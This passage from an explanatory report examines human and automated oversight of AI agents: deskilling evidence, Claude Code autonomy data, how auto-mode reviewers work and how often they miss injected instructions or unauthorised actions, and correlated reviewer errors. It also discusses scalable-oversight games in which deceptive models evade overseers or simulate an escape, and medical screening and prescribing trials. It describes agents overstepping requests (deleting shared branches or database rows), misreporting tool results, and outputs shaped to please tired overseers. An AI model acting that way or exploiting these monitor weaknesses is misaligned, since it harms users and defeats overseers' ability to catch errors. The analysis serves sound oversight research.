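Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, then followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

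| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had access to it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same.

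The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI for other patients, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. If so, that would be little help to people overseeing agents, because they work with agents every day, like the doctors in the first study.

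Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on AI. It didn't improve their results, so they may have paid little attention to it. A modest lasting loss of skill is also possible. In Budzyń's study, the odds of finding a growth were an estimated 31% lower after exposure to AI. For Pedersen's experienced doctors, the best estimate was 7% lower, with a plausible range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The studies counted different kinds of growth, but a permanent loss as large as Budzyń's estimate seems unlikely in the Norwegian group.

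A third study, by Taisuke Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But doctors would normally improve with three years of experience, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The evidence on deskilling is therefore mixed, even for a task in which the doctor still holds the camera and does the search. An agent that does the whole job leaves its user much less practice, but nobody has run a comparable study of people who supervise agents.

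### Work becomes harder to understand

Even a reviewer with time, skill and motivation may be unable to follow what an agent has done. Capable agents take on longer tasks, and many now divide them among several models that plan, act and check one another. Mitchell and colleagues point out that information can get lost between these models before any person sees the result. A user may then be unable to find out even something as simple as why the agent abandoned its first plan. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists the further risk that messages between agents drift into forms that people can't read.

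Better reasoning can also bring new mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to reason better made them more prone to "tool hallucination", such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or misreporting what a real one returned. A made-up search result in long, otherwise competent work is harder to spot than an obviously muddled answer.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) a weakening in many of the properties that let overseers see what advanced models are doing. Some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

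More capable agents could also make their work easier to understand. They can write clearer notes, split a large change into small ones and produce tests that would expose their own mistakes. Whether they do depends partly on what their developers reward. Work that is too hard to understand is therefore a less inevitable problem for oversight than the limit on reviewers' hours.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

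Mitchell and colleagues combine several of these pressures into one argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight requires attention, critical thinking, knowledge of the field and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing. Because the agent gathers the evidence, weighs the options and does the work, people have fewer occasions to use these and get worse at them. The longer someone oversees agents, the less able she is to step in when needed.

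According to this argument, oversight can also weaken over time because developers use people's approvals to judge agents and sometimes to train them. A tired overseer approves work that sounds confident and is easy to skim, so an agent trained on her approvals may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans. These make the next overseer less careful, and the cycle repeats. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as what people approve differs from what is correct.

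Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people judge a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that reading an explanation critically takes the same abilities that people are losing. The third is that well-aligned agents won't need vigilant overseers. They reply that nobody has yet built agents that reliable, and that training agents on the approvals of inattentive people won't produce them.

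That last objection has some force, because an agent with a low enough error rate does less damage even without review. But someone has to show that the rate is low enough. If the estimate is based on the errors reviewers catch, the agent will look safer than it is when reviewers start catching a smaller share of them, as happened at the shop.

The evidence for the rest of the argument is fairly strong on short-term effects. People become complacent within half an hour, and their minds wander when errors are rare. But rest, a change of task or a less predictable machine may reverse these effects, so they aren't a lasting loss of ability.

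Evidence of lasting damage is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and software developers' own complaints of losing focus. Neither shows whether those people would catch fewer of an agent's errors. The colonoscopy studies come closer to measuring this, but their results conflict. In the silent-defect experiment with 36 programmers, frequent users of agents fixed as many defects as those who rarely used them. If frequent use caused lasting damage, frequent users would be expected to fix fewer. However, the experiment was small, and the frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with.

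In the same experiment, participants did better after feedback on their earlier solutions, which suggests that overseers can also improve. Ordinary reviewers don't get this feedback. When they approve a bad change, it often causes no trouble for weeks, and when it does, nobody tells them. The harm may therefore come less from overseeing agents than from doing so without practice or feedback, both of which an employer can provide. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks and planted errors.

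The cycle between tired overseers and flattering agents is still a hypothesis. Each step is plausible, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that users prefer chatbots that agree with them, but they give no example of an agent that has gone through the whole cycle. They suggest checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. A developer could also plant the same errors in the work of successive versions of an agent. If users approved more of the work while catching fewer errors, that would be strong evidence of the cycle.

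### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

The main evidence against a simple decline comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But the share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5% to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

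Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent. On this view, people who no longer approve any actions may still be good overseers if they can intervene.

An agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. This form of oversight might improve with capability, since a better model could be better at detecting its own uncertainty.

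The reasons for these pauses matter, though. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by people and as many completed turns. The most common reasons were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why a person interrupted | Share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
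| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

Only about one pause in nine was a request for approval. In most of the others, the agent was trying to find out what the user wanted or get something it lacked. These questions are useful, but an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

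### Do more interruptions mean better oversight?

Interruptions by people are also an uncertain sign of oversight. At most about a third of them corrected the agent, and some of those only supplied information the user had left out. If that share holds for experienced users, they made corrections in about 3% of turns. They could have caught up to three-quarters of the agent's mistakes if it went wrong in 4% of turns, but at most about one in seven if it went wrong in 20%. Anthropic's study doesn't report how often the agent went wrong, so the share of mistakes users caught could have risen or fallen with experience.

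The rise from 5% to 9% could also have causes other than users becoming more vigilant. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so a new user can refuse an action at the prompt, while someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. The same objection might therefore count as an interruption only for the second user. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more attentive from the start than those who gave up after ten.

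Humans were also less involved in complex tasks, where their involvement might seem most useful. For agents built on Anthropic's models, 87% of individual actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

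Even an attentive user interrupts an agent only after it has begun to act. That is often good enough in software, where people can test the result and usually undo it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its broader sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It cautions that the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

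Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The low catch rates for permission prompts support that conclusion, but they don't show that watching agents and interrupting them works better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agents run with fewer pauses.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Customers, by contrast, intervened more as they gained experience. Either trend could result from good oversight or from declining attention, so the number of interventions alone is weak evidence of whether oversight is effective. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would need to plant the same harmless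 errors in the sessions of new and experienced users and count how many each group stopped in time.

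## Can AI reviewers replace human approval?

An automated reviewer can check an agent's actions when people can't give each one enough attention. It doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's experiment it caught far more of the clearly dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers did. Developers have already widely adopted automated review. The code editor Cursor uses it by default for new users, and since version 2.1.283 Claude Code has started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

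### One risky command

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, and it can be stored both on her computer and on a server she shares with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks the ones that look old and prepares a command to delete them. Anthropic adapted this example from its own incident log to show what auto mode should block.

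A sandbox without network access keeps the command from reaching the server, but the agent can still delete branches on the developer's computer. The agent has to request permission to leave the sandbox before it can reach the server.

Fixed rules settle some requests, such as when the developer has already allowed the agent to run code formatters. A broader rule could let the deletion through unreviewed, so auto mode ignores rules that would permit almost any command. If no rule applies, the command goes to the automated reviewer.

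In Claude Code, the reviewer starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking. If that check flags the command, the reviewer reasons through the case and makes the final decision. It should block this deletion because it is hard to reverse and the developer may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

The agent then receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way to continue. For example, it could delete the local branches and send the developer a list of the others. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval.

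### What the reviewers see

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents a similar system in Codex, the company's coding agent. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes the one in Cursor.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Most actions other than reading, editing project files and anything a narrow user rule allows | Requests to leave the sandbox, for example to use the network | Actions that the sandbox and the list of allowed commands don't cover |
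| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands | The action and the user's request, plus any project files it opens |
| When a person steps in | The agent asks, or the reviewer blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in a session | The agent asks, or the reviewer denies 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 | A block leaves the agent without a safer way to continue |

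Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its AI reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It also withholds the results of commands because they may contain hostile instructions. In its tests, showing the reviewer both made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Without them, however, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's number or made it up. Cursor lets its reviewer open files because whether a command such as "python script.py" is safe depends on what the file contains.

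### What the companies measured

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with automated review than with manual approval. In their illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 need approval. With manual approval, a person would have to answer all 720 requests. The automated reviewer approves 713 and denies 7. After four of those denials the agent finds another way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

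Most of this reduction comes from the reviewer approving 99% of requests. A reviewer that approved everything would eliminate the stops, so the 200-fold cut measures convenience. Trębacz and colleagues measured safety using mostly synthetic cases, since dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The reviewer caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far on its own, and 99.3% of those caused by instructions hidden in material the agent had read.

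Anthropic published results for auto mode's quick check alone and for the full process:

| | Quick check alone | Full process |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes nearly all the false refusals but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

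If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and an AI reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of safe ones, only one in six of its blocks stops a dangerous action. A person who got all those blocks as warnings might soon start ignoring them. An automated block usually just makes the agent try once more, so a company can tolerate many more false alarms.

Cursor's AI reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak describe testing it on 6,122 labelled actions from internal use and on synthetic dangerous actions, but they don't report what share of the dangerous actions it caught.

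Anthropic also hired outside testers. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. It also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But even without a reviewer, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the agents' own resistance accounts for nearly all of this result.

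### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. By its grading, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

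This evidence is more realistic than an experiment with planted commands, since these were users' own sessions. But the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag auto-mode sessions three times as often:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |

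In this example, auto mode has the lower rate among flagged sessions but more harmful sessions in total. This would happen whenever the systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often. Anthropic doesn't report how often the systems flagged each kind of session.

Users also chose their own mode. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, and Anthropic had said in March that it was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice did their riskiest work under manual approval, so serious harm would be more common there even if both kinds of review worked equally well. Other differences may make manual approval look better, because agents can work for longer in auto mode, which gives them more chances to do damage in each session.

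The grading could be biased too. If the model that graded the sessions has the same blind spots as auto mode's reviewer, it will overlook some of the harm that the reviewer let through.

The comparison fits Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval, but it can't show that switching to auto mode would cut a user's risk by more than half. To estimate that, Anthropic would need to assign users to the two modes at random and count serious harm across all their sessions.

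### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

A much less favourable result comes from AmPermBench, a test of auto mode by researchers outside the company. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests, many of them deliberately ambiguous. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people have jobs with similar names. Across all the requests, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something:

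| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beyond what the user authorised | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Within what the user authorised | 22 | 89 | 111 |

Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 20% of the authorised ones. In Anthropic's experiment, it had caught 89% of the dangerous commands.

The most likely reason for the difference is how obvious the danger was. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, while cancelling one job looks routine, and whether it is wrong depends on whose job it is. Auto mode's reviewer often lacks this information because it doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches.

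A smaller part of the gap comes from actions the reviewer doesn't check. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode doesn't review because developers can check them later. All 51 unauthorised edits therefore counted as misses. Without them, the reviewer still missed 64 of 91 unauthorised actions, or 70%. Tasks that involved deleting old stored files produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without those tasks, the overall miss rate would be 64%.

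Since the current version of the paper, dated 28 April 2026, Anthropic has given the reviewer more information about the project an agent is working on, so auto mode may now do better. Ji and colleagues also caution that their rate isn't comparable with the 17% miss rate Anthropic published, because they built the test from hard cases. Their rate doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary work.

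The test had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have done better, and they might not have. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who saw ordinary approval prompts approved 55% of the actions that broke a user's instructions. But the user has an advantage over any other reviewer because she knows what she meant, so the agent should ask her when her request is ambiguous.

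Agents often act on vague instructions without asking first. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues switched off approval prompts and tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 versions of routine operations tasks, most of them vague in some way. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which an agent acted, it chose the wrong target or did more than the task required. An automated reviewer might face unauthorised actions at a similar rate when instructions are vague.

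### Showing the reviewer what a command does

Automated reviewers, like people answering permission prompts, often see a command but not its effects. Those effects are easier to supply than the user's intentions, which reviewers also lack. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs the command in an isolated environment, records what changes and gives an automated reviewer a short report before it decides. If the reviewer blocks the command, the system undoes the changes.

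In a test inside Claude Code, this reviewer replaced auto mode's own, and both versions used the same models. On 682 tasks with a possible harmful outcome, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On 102 tasks where the danger was inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the share fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The models weren't Anthropic's, so the results are a better guide to the value of the extra information than to how well auto mode itself performs.

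Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command, but a safe version of the tool. Wu and colleagues used the twins to test two reviewers, outside Claude Code, with and without the report on effects:

| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stronger model, conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Stronger model, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
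| Weaker model, conversation only | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker model, with observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Without the report, the stronger model could prevent most of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless counterparts. With the report, it could distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. The report also helped the weaker model avoid false refusals, but more harm got through, so a reviewer still needs good judgement to interpret the evidence.

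The approach has limits. During the trial run, the isolated environment must block emails, payments and anything else the system couldn't undo. The reviewer also added about three seconds to each decision.

### Two reviewers can miss the same thing

A company could also add a second automated reviewer. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions. Out of 1,000 such actions, the first misses 100. If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, it misses 10% of those, and 10 actions (1%) get past both. If it misses the same actions as the first, all 100 (10%) get through.

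Most pairs of reviewers will fall somewhere between these extremes. If *m* is the miss rate of each reviewer and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

*Hidden Clones* (2026) measured such correlations for 17 models that answer questions about images. The average was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. If these correlations held for reviewers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions, two from the same family would both miss about 7.0% of those actions and two from different families about 5.8%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

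AI models' errors overlap similarly on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models as evidence that using models from different providers doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. None of these studies measured reviewers of agents' actions, so the correlation between those reviewers' errors is unknown.

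In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also couldn't verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

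OpenAI uses one underlying model to write code and to review it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that 46% of the reviewer's comments on AI-written code were followed by a code change, compared with 53% for human-written code. They interpret the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on the model's own code. But these rates cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they can't reveal errors that the model missed both when writing and when reviewing.

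A sandbox or a backup doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so adding one may reduce harm more than adding a second model that evaluates the same command in much the same way.

### When the reviewer is weaker than the agent

Each review delays the agent, so companies have a reason to use smaller models as reviewers. Cursor chose a small model to limit this delay. But Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at recognising both risks and users' intentions, and a small reviewer may fall further behind as agents improve.

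Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how this gap affects oversight. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors, often with the help of weaker but trusted AI systems. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They then estimated how often the overseer would win if the opponent were 400 points stronger in general ability on the Elo scale. (In chess, where the scale comes from, a player with a 400-point advantage wins about ten times out of eleven.)

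| Game | Overseer's estimated success |
|---|---:|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden opponent in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Detecting deliberately hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing a simulated AI escape | 9.4% |

The debate result is barely better than the 50% a judge would be expected to get by guessing. In general, the overseer's chances fell further as the gap grew.

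These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each work 90% of the time works only 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that adding steps helps when the game favours the overseer, but that a single step appears best when it favours the opponent.

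The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the opponents were models instructed to deceive. Most of an agent's mistakes aren't attempts at sabotage, so the low success rates don't predict how often an automated reviewer will miss ordinary errors. In the coding game, stronger opponents won more often because they were better at producing flaws that worked, not because they were better at hiding them. The results matter most for an agent that deliberately conceals its aims, and Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review shouldn't be relied on to protect against such an agent.

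*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods that make agents act cautiously with conformal methods, which use past cases to guarantee that an error rate stays below a chosen limit. Such guarantees usually hold only while new cases resemble past ones, and that resemblance may not last when developers replace their agents every few months.

### What is left for people

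Even if automated reviewers handle individual approvals, people still have to decide what the reviewers should allow. Auto mode comes with more than 20 blocking rules, and a company can add its own or specify which servers and services it trusts. A single rule against deleting shared branches that the user hasn't named would cover every developer in the company. Spending a few minutes on such a rule may prevent more harm than spending them answering approval prompts.

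The rules also need maintenance. When Cursor's reviewer allowed the same case six times out of ten and blocked it the rest of the time, Gomes and McPeak usually found that the policy or the instructions were unclear. OpenAI advises companies to adjust the sandbox if harmless requests keep reaching the reviewer, so that the sandbox covers that work, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve it.

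People also handle the exceptions, which in OpenAI's example are only 3 actions out of 10,000. That leaves the user time to examine each one. But in Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts judged them no better, which suggests that extra time isn't enough. These cases are also harder than most, because the agent has already failed to find an acceptable alternative. The user should therefore see why the reviewer refused and what the action would do. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

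Finally, someone has to audit the reviewer, including the actions it approved, because checking blocked actions can only find safe ones it wrongly refused. Suppose 1 reviewed action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer misses 10% of those. Then only about 1 approved action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of containing one. An auditor would learn more by sampling mainly the kinds of action that could do serious harm, and by giving the reviewer some actions known to be dangerous to measure how many it catches. An auditor can also take longer than someone answering a permission prompt, because no agent is waiting, and can check what each action did.

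## When can medicine safely reduce human review?

A missed tumour or an unsuitable drug can go unnoticed for years, so an auditor in medicine may have to wait that long to learn the effect of a decision. Researchers in Sweden nevertheless ran one of the strongest tests of reduced human review so far. In a trial of more than 100,000 women, they had fewer radiologists read most of the scans from half the participants, then counted the cancers diagnosed before the next screening.

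The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), took place in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), with a system that used an AI's risk score to assign each mammogram to one radiologist or two.

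### From two readers to one

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two systems. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans went to a single reader. That means roughly 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, a 45% cut, close to the 44.2% the researchers measured.

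*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives the detection rates below, and HealthDay (2026) gives the rates of interval cancer, the trial's main outcome:

| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
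| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Why interval cancers matter

An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Detection rates alone can't show whether a single reader misses more cancers, because nobody knows how many there were to find. The AI group could have found more slow-growing cancers while missing more fast-growing ones. Interval cancers provide a measure of missed cases, which a company lacks when it counts only the errors its reviewers catch.

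Missed cancers take time to appear, so the interim analysis Sánchez describes, of the first 80,033 women, could show that detection hadn't declined but not how many cancers the readers had missed.

Some interval cancers weren't visible at screening. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sort them into those where a reader had missed the cancer, those with minimal signs and those with no visible signs. Even perfect reading would leave some interval cancers, so the comparison that matters is between MASAI's two groups.

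The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancer in the AI group and 93 in the other. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* overstates the result. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that the 12% fall was not statistically significant. With so few cases, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of a third to a rise of almost a fifth. But MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse than double reading by more than a margin fixed in advance. AI-supported reading passed that test, with far less work for radiologists.

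Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore wouldn't have shown up before the next screening. Some would probably have been found then, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The expert panel considers a benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should provide better evidence, because they should find fewer cancers if AI-supported reading is finding them earlier.

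Automation bias could lead a single radiologist reading a low-scoring scan to overlook a cancer that the AI hadn't marked, as readers did in the earlier breast-screening experiment. If this had happened often in MASAI, and better detection elsewhere hadn't made up for it, interval cancers should have risen.

### Removing the last reader

In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan. If nobody reads the scans that the AI rates as low-risk, the cancers it misses go undetected until the woman has symptoms or comes back for her next screening.

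Norwegian data suggest how many cancers might be among those scans. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested how the software would have scored cancers that screening had found. The version used in MASAI gave 87.1% of them the top score of 10, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. That left about 13% with scores from 1 to 9 under the older version and 6.5% under the newer one.

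If a programme that finds five cancers per 1,000 women stopped reading scans that scored below 10, it would miss about 0.65 of those five with the older version and 0.33 with the newer one. Either loss is larger than the fall in interval cancers in MASAI, which was 0.21 per 1,000 women. A programme could leave only the lowest-scoring scans unread and miss fewer cancers, but it would save less work.

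Of the three prospective trials of AI-supported reading in the systematic review, only ScreenTrustCAD tested AI alone. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers, and AI alone found 2% fewer (plausible range from 7% fewer to 4% more). This is encouraging, but in the trial's paired design radiologists read the same scans, so no woman depended on the AI alone. The trial can estimate what AI would find by itself, but not what happens to women over several years when only AI reads their scans.

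Regulators have allowed fully automated readings for some other tests. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. In the supporting study of 900 patients, it detected 87% of cases that were more than mild. Patients with a negative result are told to repeat the test in 12 months, which limits how long a missed case can go unnoticed. In Europe, Oxipit's ChestLink was certified in 2022 to report on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

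### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether AI can take over a decision that normally requires a licensed prescriber. In January 2026, the telehealth company Doctronic began offering AI renewals of existing prescriptions there under a temporary waiver of state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

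A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the photo against Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions, and asks about her condition, side effects, allergies and other drugs. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

The original list had 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It left out controlled substances and injections. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, which treats headaches.

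The system must refer a case to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, if information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. A more recent prescription with a different dose also triggers a referral. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician too.

The agreement set out three phases of review:

| Phase | Original threshold | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
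| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

If physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 80. If they found none among 1,250, it could still be as high as about 1 in 400, assuming they catch every dangerous renewal they see. The original threshold also counted all drugs together, an average of little more than one patient per drug, so some drugs could have reached phase 2 without a physician checking any of their renewals.

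The office has since tightened this rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to phase 2, and the office must approve the move.

### What the first results measure

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Per 1,000 requests, the published rates come to:

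| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Renew | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Refer to a physician | 193 | 87 (thought the referral overcautious) |

Physicians therefore agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and that at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. But only the renewals that the first physician objected to seem to have had a second review, so it could only raise the approval rate. A second physician might also have objected to some renewals that the first approved.

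The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might have had no way of knowing. Their agreement with the AI is therefore a weaker test than MASAI's interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed regardless of what the first readers had thought. The office has begun an independent review.

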